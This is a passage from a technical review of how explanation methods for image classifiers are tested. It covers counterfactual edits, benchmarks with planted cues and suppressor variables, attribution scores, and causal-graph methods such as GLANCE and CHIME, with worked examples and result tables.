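### When an edit changes too much

Image generators can change properties that can't be isolated by outlining part of the image, such as a person's age. Ideally, the edited picture differs from the original in only one concept. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, a network was trained on faces in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a woman wearing glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman, but only 0.40 when the glasses were edited out. If the edit changed nothing else, removing the glasses caused the drop.

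Generators learn which features tend to occur together, so they often change several at once. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an existing editor that put dark patches on some women's chins when used to make them look older. Beards are correlated with age among the men in the dataset, and the editor had apparently applied that association to women.

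Suppose a classifier's score rises by *a* when concept C is present and by *b* when concept D is present. If editing C also adds D to a share *p* of the pictures, the measured effect of C is *a* + *pb*. For example, if wrinkles raise the score by 0.1, a beard raises it by 0.4, and adding wrinkles also adds a beard to half the faces, the measured effect of wrinkles is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, three times the true effect.

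In the worst case, the editor reproduces the full correlation between C and D. Then p is the difference between how often D appears with C and without it, and a + pb equals the observed difference. The experiment therefore gives the same wrong answer as doing no experiment.

*Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes this mixing of attributes as a persistent problem for several kinds of generator, including those that edit from a written instruction. It also distinguishes edits that modify only the target attribute from causal edits. The choice between them depends on the question, as with season and temperature. An edit that ages a face and turns the hair grey measures the total effect of age on the prediction, while one that keeps the hair brown measures the effect of the other signs of age. Either can be useful, but an edit that also adds a beard to a woman's chin measures neither effect.

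An edit can also change the prediction without changing any recognisable concept. Networks are sensitive to faint patterns that people barely notice, and some of these patterns fool several networks in the same way. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) warns that common quality measures for edited images miss such patterns if they also fool the models used for evaluation. It recommends checking whether training another classifier on the edited images improves it, since meaningless patterns would not help it. The paper's own editor changes one learned direction at a time. On this test, it beat a rival on faces, 35.5 to 23.4, but lost on artificial images of squares, 77.0 to 90.6.

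### Edited medical scans

These problems led Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, to edit scans without a generator. When one neural network edits the pictures used to explain another, they argue, it is hard to tell which of the two an edit describes. Their method starts with a scan that the classifier considers healthy:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier considers diseased.
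2. Take the pixel values from ReX's explanation of that scan.
3. In a small rectangle of the healthy scan, move the pixels step by step towards those values until the prediction changes.
4. If it does not change, try a larger rectangle.

The researchers tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that classifiers had labeled negative, correctly or not. They counted an edit as successful if it changed the prediction and stayed within a set distance of the original on LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgments of similarity. Using ReX's complete sets, they succeeded on 85% of the brain scans with a limit of 0.25 and on 67% of the skin lesions with a looser limit of 0.48.

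Two generators tested for comparison also changed many predictions, but they altered much more of the image, and some of their edited images seemed to show a different sample. One generator produced unusually similar edited images, which suggests that it had learned a single change that worked on almost any scan. At looser limits, both generators succeeded more often than the new method on skin lesions.

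A small edit that changes the prediction is good evidence that the scan lies close to the classifier's boundary between "healthy" and "diseased". It is weaker evidence about the concept the classifier uses, because slightly brighter pixels in a rectangle need not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, not simulate disease. If a medically meaningless change is enough to produce a diagnosis, the classifier has a fault. They leave the question of whether clinicians find such pictures useful for later work.

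Kelly and colleagues explain why edited scans and heatmaps should differ, though they do not measure agreement between them. A heatmap marks what supports the current prediction, while an edited scan shows a change that would reverse it. The difference matters most for negative results. When a classifier misses a tumour, a heatmap for "no tumour" has no obvious region to mark, but an auditor can select the tumour and test how much it would have to change before the classifier detected it.

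## Tests of attribution methods when the right answer is planted

Editing a scan shows whether one change affects the prediction, but not whether a whole heatmap is right. For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows exactly which pixels the network used. An outline of the main object is a poor substitute, because the network may use the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a set of X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on these pictures would learn to rely on the cross. A heatmap that highlighted the cross would then be correct, but a user would think the method had failed.

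Researchers plant the right answer by building the data or the network so that they know beforehand what a correct heatmap should mark.

### Two kinds of ground truth

A planted answer can describe the data or the model. Ground truth about the data is the set of pixels that carry information about the label, while ground truth about the model is the set of pixels that affect its output, whether or not it should use them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) draws this distinction and tests heatmaps against ground truth about the model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tests them against ground truth about the data.

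The two ground truths can conflict. In the earlier suppressor example, the brightness of the grass affected the model's output but was not associated with the label. An explanation that marks the grass is therefore correct if the test counts features the model uses, but wrong if it counts only features associated with the label. A method's error rate means little until we know which ground truth the designers used.

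### A planted cue that the user does not know about

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested attribution methods without a planted answer. It replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the heatmaps changed. A heatmap that stays the same cannot describe what the network learned. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network, depended very little on the higher layers. Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, since a heatmap can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

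Four years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in the training pictures. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands that a network had to sort into five stages of bone development. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class.

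They then checked that the network relied on the cue. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the network had put in another class, added the cue and ran the network again. If more than 85% switched to the cue's class, they counted the network as relying on it. A network counted as clean only if fewer than 10% switched, for every cue and every class. Because this check intervenes on the picture, it shows what the network does, with no need to infer it from the training data.

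The researchers compared each heatmap with a map that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. They treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. All the pictures behind these figures contained the tag:

| Pictures and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
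| Hands, clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, clean | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, clean | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation had the best results for networks that relied on the tag, but it also marked the tag strongly for clean networks, as we might expect of a method that depends so little on the higher layers. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more when the network ignored it than when the network relied on it, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

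The methods did worse with the blurred background, which they could not reliably flag even when the picture contained it.

A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without one. On such pictures, heatmaps from a clean network and from one that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the user could not detect the problem from the heatmaps. The lower scores don't quite establish this, because they indicate only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the maps do differ. But the user has only one of the two maps, and maps from two separately trained clean networks might differ just as much.

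The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". The medians were:

| Explanation shown | Clean network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Clean network, warned about cues | Faulty network, warned about cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
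| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty network. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered its median rating by a point, but only to 3, which indicates indecision. The only people who clearly rejected the network knew what kind of fault to look for and saw TCAV scores. A warning is especially valuable with TCAV because the analyst must name the concept to test. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores did not show that the network relied on the tag.

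TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps, which seems to contradict the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, where TCAV gave the maximum score to a colour that had no effect. The training data probably explain the difference. Colour was correlated with class in their training images, whereas nothing in a clean network's training data here linked the tag to any class.

### Information that people cannot see

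Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about unknown cues. They first criticized the similarity measure, testing it on ideal heatmaps made by hand and on pure noise. When the cue was present, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so the measure barely distinguished ideal explanations from noise. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had reported a similarity near zero for two random images, so the measure evidently depends on details of the maps.

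Their alternative replaces the user with a second classifier, a detector:

1. Plant a square, a stripe or random noise in one class of simple artificial pictures.
2. Train 100 networks that rely on the cue and 100 that do not, each from different starting weights.
3. Train the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each type, telling it which type each explanation came from.
4. Test it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is chance.

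| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | 3D shapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

The detector could even use heatmaps of cue-free pictures from another class. It was right for 98% to 100% of these with 3D shapes and 59% to 69% with flat ones. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing unusual in such heatmaps.

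This does not overturn the earlier result. The detector was trained on 140 networks of known status, half of which had been trained with the same cue it was meant to detect. An auditor with a single network has no such training set. The detector may also have relied on general traces of how the networks were trained, since it succeeded on pictures unrelated to the cue. Training it on squares and testing it on stripes would be closer to the auditor's problem.

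### How designers know what the network uses

Even if every picture of one class contains a planted square, a network may learn to recognize the class from other features. If a heatmap then misses the square, we can't tell whether the method failed or the network never used the square. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the network used the planted cue by adding it to images and counting the predictions that changed. Other researchers have used different safeguards, some much weaker.

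Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, removed the doubt by choosing the weights of small networks themselves. Each network performs one simple operation on a row of numbers, such as a weighted sum. In another, one feature can cancel the effect of a second, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. A third returns "true" if any of its inputs is true. The average squared errors of the scores were:

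| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Any input true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

Every method in the table was right about the weighted sum. Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate the same quantity, the Shapley value, so the large gap between their results in the table probably comes from the estimation and not from Shapley values themselves.

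Even with a hand-built network, people can disagree about the correct score. Lee and colleagues derive their answers by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. When several inputs are each enough for the output, people can reasonably divide the credit in other ways, as with the model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. A score of zero for a feature that can never affect the output is much harder to dispute.

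One of their tests uses such features, which add the same amount to the evidence for every class and so never change the class probabilities. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network, should score them at zero, but its implementation in the popular software library Captum had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it. Users of the library could easily have blamed DeepLIFT for the error or believed the incorrect scores.

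For images, Lee and colleagues trained their networks in the usual way. They placed shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and varied whether the background helped to predict the class. The share of a convolutional network's attribution that fell on the object dropped from 94%–96% with uninformative backgrounds to 50%–53% with informative ones, as we would hope if the network had started to use the background.

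For a transformer, only 68% to 71% of the attribution fell on the object when the background was uninformative. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because transformers lack the built-in preference for nearby pixels that convolutional networks have. The methods may also work less well on transformers, as Grad-CAM seems to. Without hand-set weights, it is again unclear whether the method or the network is at fault. Swapping the backgrounds and counting how many predictions change would help to settle this.

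### Measuring importance by removing parts

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues train a network without controlling which features it learns, then measure which ones it uses. They start from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds whose species depends on the combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They define the importance of a part as f(x) − f(x without the part), the change in the network's output when the part is removed. The same bird can be drawn without a wing, so nobody has to choose what to put in its place. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce a kind of image that is new to the network.

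In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied this approach to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, with 47 species and a ResNet50 network. They compared six methods with the measured importance:

| Method | Similarity to the measured importance (1 is perfect) | Separating relevant from irrelevant places (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 |
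| RISE, which shows the network random parts of the picture | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 |

LIME came last on similarity and first on avoiding empty space. Both LIME and Kernel SHAP divided the picture into regions that separated the bird from the background, so they easily avoided marking empty space, but their low similarity scores show that they divided the credit badly among the bird's parts. The similarity scores of the three gradient-based methods had a standard deviation of about 0.43, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so these methods probably did very well on some pictures and failed almost completely on others.

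The measured importance correctly describes the network, but under only one definition of importance. The earlier "V or C" classifier needs only one of the two shapes, so when a picture contains both, removing one part at a time gives each shape an importance of zero. A Shapley value that gave each shape half the credit would count as an error. Some of the low similarity scores may therefore reflect different definitions of importance.

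Domeniconi and colleagues use accuracy as evidence that their networks relied on the planted feature. They pasted circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every shape appeared on the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not help a network tell the shapes apart. The networks were right about 99% of the time, which is strong evidence that they used the shape but weaker evidence that they used all of it. A network could tell a filled square from a filled triangle by the corners alone, and a heatmap that correctly marked only the corners would then score lower for leaving out the rest of the shape.

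### Testing the tests

Most published comparisons use ordinary photographs and score the heatmaps without a planted answer. Domeniconi and colleagues used their shapes mainly to test whether such scores can be trusted. One such score, Average Drop, dims the pixels that the heatmap marks as less important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. A smaller fall gives a better score, so a heatmap that marks the entire picture as important gets a perfect score because it leaves the picture unchanged.

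A newer composite score was meant to fix this by also penalising large heatmaps, but the researchers got a good score with a map that had the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. Another score, ROAD, replaces the most and least important pixels in turn and compares the effects. These trivial maps did badly on ROAD, but it depends only on how the pixels are ranked. When Domeniconi and colleagues stretched the values of a heatmap so that far more of the picture lit up, its ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Their own score, ARCC, which combines ROAD with penalties for size and instability, fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

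ARCC matched the planted answers best on the shapes and was about level with ROAD on FunnyBirds. Average Drop matched them least well on both. ARCC's designers chose its components based on faults they had found in earlier scores, so a test on someone else's planted data, like FunnyBirds, is more convincing.

Kavak and Wachinger also used scores such as deletion and insertion in their comparison of 15 methods, published in November 2026. They further warn that one rival method, DiffIG, chooses its paths using a reward trained on the same score its developers used to evaluate it. A high score then shows that the training worked, but is weak evidence that the heatmap describes the classifier.

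### Tests with suppressor variables

While the tests so far check whether a heatmap matches the model, tests with suppressor variables check whether it marks only pixels associated with the label. Wilming and colleagues built each picture from a pattern that depends on the class, a distracting pattern that does not, and random noise. Some pixels, the suppressors, contained no class pattern, but a classifier could use them to remove the distracting pattern from other pixels. They trained linear classifiers, in which the importance of each weight is easy to see, and most of the common explanation methods still failed to separate the informative pixels from the suppressors.

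A later benchmark, XAI-TRIS, extends this to nonlinear networks. Its 40,000 pictures contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks, like those in Tetris, on a noisy background. In the simplest version, the block's shape determines the class. In another, every picture contains both blocks, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both bright or both dark). In the hardest, the blocks' position and rotation vary between pictures. The designers can also smooth the noise so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A network can then use the pixels around a block to subtract noise from the block, which makes those pixels suppressors.

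Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, developed PatternLocal to avoid marking such pixels. It converts the weights of a local explanation into patterns:

1. Explain the picture with LIME or a similar method to get a weight wᵢ for each region.
2. Take the training pictures and weight them by their closeness to the picture.
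3. For each one, calculate the output of the simple model, ỹ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ….
4. Score each region by Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ), where λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable.

A region now scores highly if it varies together with the simple model's output, whatever its weight. The researchers' example shows why this helps. Let s₁ and s₂ be signals and d be noise, all mutually independent with variance 1. The label depends on whether the signals have the same sign, and the classifier sees x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. It can recover the product of the signals exactly by calculating (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃).

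At s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, the gradient of this product gives the three features weights of 1, 2 and 1. A heatmap based on these weights would treat the pure noise x₃ as no less important than x₁. But the simple model's output is

x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = s₁ + 2s₂,

so the noise has cancelled. The covariances with x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 2 and 0, and the suppressor disappears from the explanation.

The cancellation is exact only if step 2 hardly changes the covariances. Gjølbye and colleagues state the result for any weighting that depends only on distance, but giving nearby pictures more weight makes the signals and the noise correlated. With Gaussian weights of standard deviation 1, the covariances are about 0.58, 0.92 and 0.17. The suppressor's score is then 18% of the largest, compared with 50% before the conversion, and it grows as the weighting narrows.

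On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on two blocks or when the blocks moved. But when the blocks moved over smoothed noise, simple edge filters did as well or better. Edge filters do not use the classifier, so they cannot explain its predictions. They can still score well here because the planted answer describes the data and the blocks have sharp edges.

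The researchers also tested real brain scans with artificial lesions. The size of the improvement depended heavily on which regions they counted:

| Method | Importance outside the lesions, all regions | Importance outside the lesions, only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace edge filter | 96% | 100% |

With every region included, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than Integrated Gradients. When only the strongest scores were counted, it had far fewer false positives than LIME, but most of its importance still lay outside the lesions. Part of this was unavoidable, because its regions did not follow the lesions' borders. Integrated Gradients had fewer false positives on average, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. PatternLocal did best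 on a measure of how far the importance in the strongest scores lay from the lesions, at 0.10 compared with 0.17 for Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for LIME.

In these comparisons, the researchers also tuned the methods' settings on images for which they knew the right answer, which a hospital could not do. This helped PatternLocal, which had four settings to tune, while plain gradients had none.

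### From planted cues to natural images

False alarms probably generalize to natural images better than successes do. A hospital tag is small, has clear edges and occupies its own pixels. If a heatmap marks the tag for a network that ignores it, we have little reason to trust the same method when it marks a zebra's flank. Finding a tag that the network does use is much easier than separating a wing's pattern from its shape, so success with tags is weak evidence that a method can handle wings.

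The ranking of methods is even less likely to carry over. In the study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the similarity between plain gradients and the measured importance was 0.98 for tables of numbers and 0.38 for silhouettes. The edge filters that did well on moving blocks failed on the brain scans, whose lesions have soft borders. In XAI-Units, the error of Integrated Gradients on cancelling features fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on a trained one, possibly because a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. Even on natural photographs, the ARCC score of DeepLIFT was 0.54 for one network and 0.07 for another.

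The intervention that Adebayo and colleagues used to verify reliance can be used on real networks, because it requires no planted training data. An auditor who suspects that a network uses hospital tags can add a tag to X-rays without one and count how many predictions change. But the auditor has to suspect the tag first, and in the study with 200 people, heatmaps gave only limited help with that.

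## Tests of learned causal graphs, and how false causal claims arise

Two projects from 2022, GLANCE and CHIME, tested causal graphs of classifiers against planted answers. GLANCE's graphs were almost perfect, but its planted answers describe how image attributes depend on each other, not what the classifier uses. CHIME's planted answers are about the classifier, and its results were much weaker.

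### GLANCE

Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *GLANCE*, learn a graph by experiment instead of by testing for independence. They train an image generator to rebuild pictures from the classifier's internal features, and match some of the generator's inputs to known attributes, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. They then build the graph:

1. Raise or lower one feature by a fixed amount and generate the new picture.
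2. Pass this picture back through the classifier's internal layers and record which other features changed.
3. Set each changed feature directly to its new value and record what changes this time.
4. Draw an arrow wherever a change exceeds a threshold, leaving out the indirect effects found in step 3.

Suppose thickening a digit makes it both wider and brighter. If widening alone, by the same amount, makes it just as bright, GLANCE keeps the path thickness → width → intensity and drops the direct edge thickness → intensity.

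Kori and colleagues tested this on four datasets of handwritten digits, which they altered so that some attributes depended on others. Their correctness index is the number of correct arrows minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of true arrows.

| True arrows between attributes | GLANCE | LiNGAM method | GES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness → intensity | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Intensity → thickness | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
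| Thickness → slant | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Thickness → slant, thickness → width, slant → width, width → intensity | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The comparison favours GLANCE because it could run experiments on the generator, while the other two methods had only observational data. With just two linked attributes, GES cannot determine which one causes the other, because both directions imply the same independences.

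The index also seems to count an arrow from each attribute to the image, and these arrows are true by construction. If so, the first three graphs have three arrows each, and a method that found only the two arrows to the image would score two thirds, as GES did on all three. In the fourth graph, finding only the arrows to the image would score 0.50, which is higher than GES's score.

A bigger limitation is that the known graphs do not include the digit's class. Thickening a digit does not have to brighten it, so the arrow from thickness to intensity describes how the researchers made the pictures. The arrow would be equally correct whether a classifier relied heavily on thickness or barely responded to it. Kori and colleagues also explained a classifier that recognises gender in photographs of faces, but they had no known graph for those photographs and had to assume one.

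They then compared GLANCE's scores for individual pictures with four attribution methods, using two more measures that they defined themselves:

| Measure | GLANCE | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Stability | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −1.40 | −2.53 |

*Higher is better on both measures.*

Faithfulness here is the information the explanation shares with the generator's features, scaled to a maximum of 1. An explanation that copied the features would score 1 without showing which of them affect the output. Stability is the negative variance of the scores across noisy copies of an image, so a method that gave every image the same heatmap would get the best possible score, 0. These results are therefore weak evidence that GLANCE describes classifiers better than heatmaps do.

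### CHIME

Biswas and colleagues' method, CHIME, uses SmoothGrad heatmaps to mark the important parts of each picture, and crowd workers then name the objects, colours and shapes they see in those parts. In the experiments, 58 people produced 565 annotations of 275 pictures, with one person per picture. The researchers turned these annotations into a graph in two ways. The first used a fixed template, in which an object affects its colour and shape, and all three affect the prediction. The second used an algorithm that infers a direction for each pair of concepts separately. They then used linear regression to estimate the size of each effect.

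To plant answers, they trained two networks, Inception V3 and SqueezeNet, on pictures of kitchen utensils in which each class had a typical background colour or shape. For Inception V3, they published the five concepts with the largest effects according to the template:

| Class | Planted background | In the top five? | Planted shape | In the top five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner cutlery | Black | Yes | Rectangle | No |
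| Fish slice | Green | No | Rectangle | Roughly, as "square" |
| Tea spoon | Yellow | Yes | Rectangle and circle | Rectangle only |

CHIME found two of the three backgrounds. For the fish slice, it missed green and ranked blue second, although blue appeared in only a few pictures the researchers had added as noise. For the tea spoon, it ranked green above the planted yellow. Green was the background of the fish slices, so a positive effect of green on "tea spoon" is hard to explain unless the table omits minus signs.

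CHIME also includes a causal check, which a picture passes if the network is right more often when the five strongest concepts are present than when the five weakest are. The average pass rate ranged from 37.5% to 57%, depending on the network and how the graph was built. We would expect a meaningless ranking of concepts to pass about 50% of the time, or somewhat less with ties. The standard errors were 9 to 15 percentage points, so the results are compatible with a meaningless ranking. The check also does not alter the pictures, so even a high pass rate could come from confounding.

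The researchers then searched the web for pictures showing the strongest concepts of each class. The network ranked the expected class first for 34% to 41% of these pictures, and first or second for 68% to 74%. If it was choosing among only three classes, random guessing would give 33% and 67%.

The template and the pairwise algorithm often gave different results for which concepts mattered most. For Inception V3 and dinner cutlery with planted colours, they selected similar concepts but ranked them in nearly the opposite order. At least one of these rankings must be wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

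Finally, CHIME can find only concepts that a heatmap has marked and a worker has named. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, SmoothGrad and other methods could not reliably flag a blurred background. A cue that the heatmap misses in this way never becomes a column in the table, so the causal analysis cannot recover it.

### A missing concept

When a concept that the classifier uses is missing from the table, another concept can take its place. Biswas and colleagues mention a 2016 model meant to recognise "criminality" in faces. A later case study found that the pictures of criminals were mugshots and the other pictures came from promotional websites.

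Suppose such a classifier responds only to the mugshot backdrop, which nobody has recorded, and is tested on equal numbers of mugshots and promotional photographs. It outputs "criminal" for 90% of the mugshots and 10% of the promotional photographs. People smile in 10% of the mugshots and 70% of the promotional photographs. The classifier then outputs "criminal" for 20% of the smiling faces and 70% of the unsmiling ones.

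PC would draw an arrow from "smile" to the prediction, although editing a smile into a mugshot would not change the prediction. FCI would at least draw smile o→ Ŷ, which allows for a hidden common cause, like the circle omitted from the example with the bars. Adding a column for the backdrop removes the false arrow, because among pictures with a mugshot backdrop, the classifier outputs "criminal" 90% of the time whether or not the person smiles.

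A missing concept can also spoil an experiment meant to check the graph. Bjøru and colleagues warn that an image generator is more likely to mix up two correlated concepts if only one of them is in the vocabulary.

### Noisy annotation

Recording the right concept is not enough if the records contain mistakes. In the same example, suppose annotators record the backdrop but sometimes get it wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated to the smile. Some pictures recorded as mugshots are then really promotional photographs, most of which show a smile.

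| Backdrop records that are wrong | "Criminal" among smiling faces recorded as mugshots | "Criminal" among other faces recorded as mugshots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 68% | 89% |
| 20% | 39% | 84% |

*Calculated from the invented figures above.*

With 5% errors, holding the recorded backdrop fixed still leaves a gap of 21 percentage points, so the graph keeps the false arrow from the smile alongside the correct one from the backdrop. More pictures would make this worse, because the gap comes from the errors rather than chance, and a larger table makes it easier to detect.

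Real annotations can be much less accurate than this, as the infiltration labels in the X-ray study were. CHIME has only one annotator per picture, so there is no way to measure how often annotators disagree. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent annotators could have produced some of their results by chance.

### Too little data

With too few pictures, FCI can conclude that a classifier ignores a feature it uses. Earlier, FCI used the camera's angle to show that grass did not affect the prediction, because the angle changed the amount of grass but was independent of the output. Suppose now that the classifier does use grass, but only weakly:

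- Half the pictures have the camera pointing down. Grass is visible in 60% of those and 40% of the rest.
- The classifier outputs "zebra" for 60% of pictures with grass and 40% of those without.

The angle then affects the prediction through the grass, but only slightly. The classifier outputs "zebra" for 52% of pictures with the camera down and 48% of the rest. With 500 pictures, a chi-square test at the 5% level would detect the two stronger associations nearly always, but this one only about 15% of the time. When the test misses it, FCI treats angle and prediction as independent and draws grass ↔ Ŷ, so more than 80% of the time it would wrongly rule out grass as a cause. Detecting the association 80% of the time would take about 4,900 pictures.

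Chance can also create associations. If 26 concepts had nothing to do with the prediction, about one of them would still appear associated with it in a first test at the 5% level.

A large dataset does not solve the problem if the concept is rare. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) added an artificial effect of a tenth of a standard deviation to 89,931 quarterly company records. Their test found the effect 47% of the time when the event that caused it occurred 200 times, and needed about 752 occurrences to find it 80% of the time. The same arithmetic would apply to a finding that appears on very few X-rays.

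### Arrows that someone fixed in advance

Some arrows in a "discovered" graph are assumed in advance rather than learned from the data. CHIME's template, for example, always includes an arrow from the object to the colours in the picture. That makes sense for a bronze knife, but the green background behind a fish slice was there because the researchers chose such pictures. The template would still count the background's influence on the network as an indirect effect of the fish slice.

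In December 2025, Bjøru and colleagues tried to explain two networks that judged from a photograph of a celebrity's face whether the person was young or attractive. A program looked for dependent pairs among the recorded concepts, and a language model decided which concept in each pair was the cause. The researchers also overrode the data in places. For example, they treated age and gender as independent, although the two are correlated in the photo collection.

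One of the resulting arrows ran from gender to smiling, and the researchers questioned it. They suggest that the association could come from social expectations, which would make the arrow a reasonable simplification, or from how photographs got into the collection, which would make it false. A language model may supply general knowledge, such as that age causes grey hair, but this is not enough to determine how a particular collection was assembled.

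The effect of gender on the prediction depends on why gender and smiling are associated. Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men smile, a smile raises the probability of the output "attractive" by 20 percentage points, and gender can affect the output only through smiling. If gender affects smiling, its effect on the prediction is 0.2 × 20 = 4 percentage points. If the association comes from the selection of photographs, the effect is zero, even though the data are the same.

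Published results from Bjøru and colleagues show this dependence. They estimated the probability that makeup would reverse the network's decision for young women without makeup whom it had classed as unattractive. The estimate was 0.410 with their graph, in which makeup affects the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 when they treated the concepts as independent. They also give a range of 0.401 to 0.442, but it covers only causal models with the same arrows, so its narrowness does not rule out a wrong arrow.

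### How reliable the algorithms are on realistic data

Researchers usually evaluate causal discovery on simulated data, where they know the true graph. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that in many simulations, sorting the variables by variance nearly recovers the causal order, because variance accumulates along a chain of causes. For example, if A has a variance of 1 and B = 2A + noise, where the noise also has a variance of 1, then B has a variance of 2² × 1 + 1 = 5.

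They measured this with "varsortability", the share of causal paths that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged more than 0.94 in their simulations, where 0.5 would be chance. A simple method that sorted variables by variance and used regression to choose the arrows did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-known algorithms. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, the two algorithms no longer recovered the true graph.

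Varsortability was only 0.57 on real protein measurements. In a table of yes-or-no concepts, a column's variance depends only on how common the concept is, so it does not indicate which concepts cause which. Reisach and colleagues did not expect PC to depend on the scale of the data, so their criticism does not apply directly to most of the graphs described here. But it is a reason to distrust high simulation scores when choosing an algorithm for image concepts.

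Some clues to causal direction remain after rescaling. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ where each effect equals its cause plus noise of variance 1, and X₁ also has variance 1, the correlation is 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.82 between X₂ and X₃. This rise in correlation along the chain reveals its direction.

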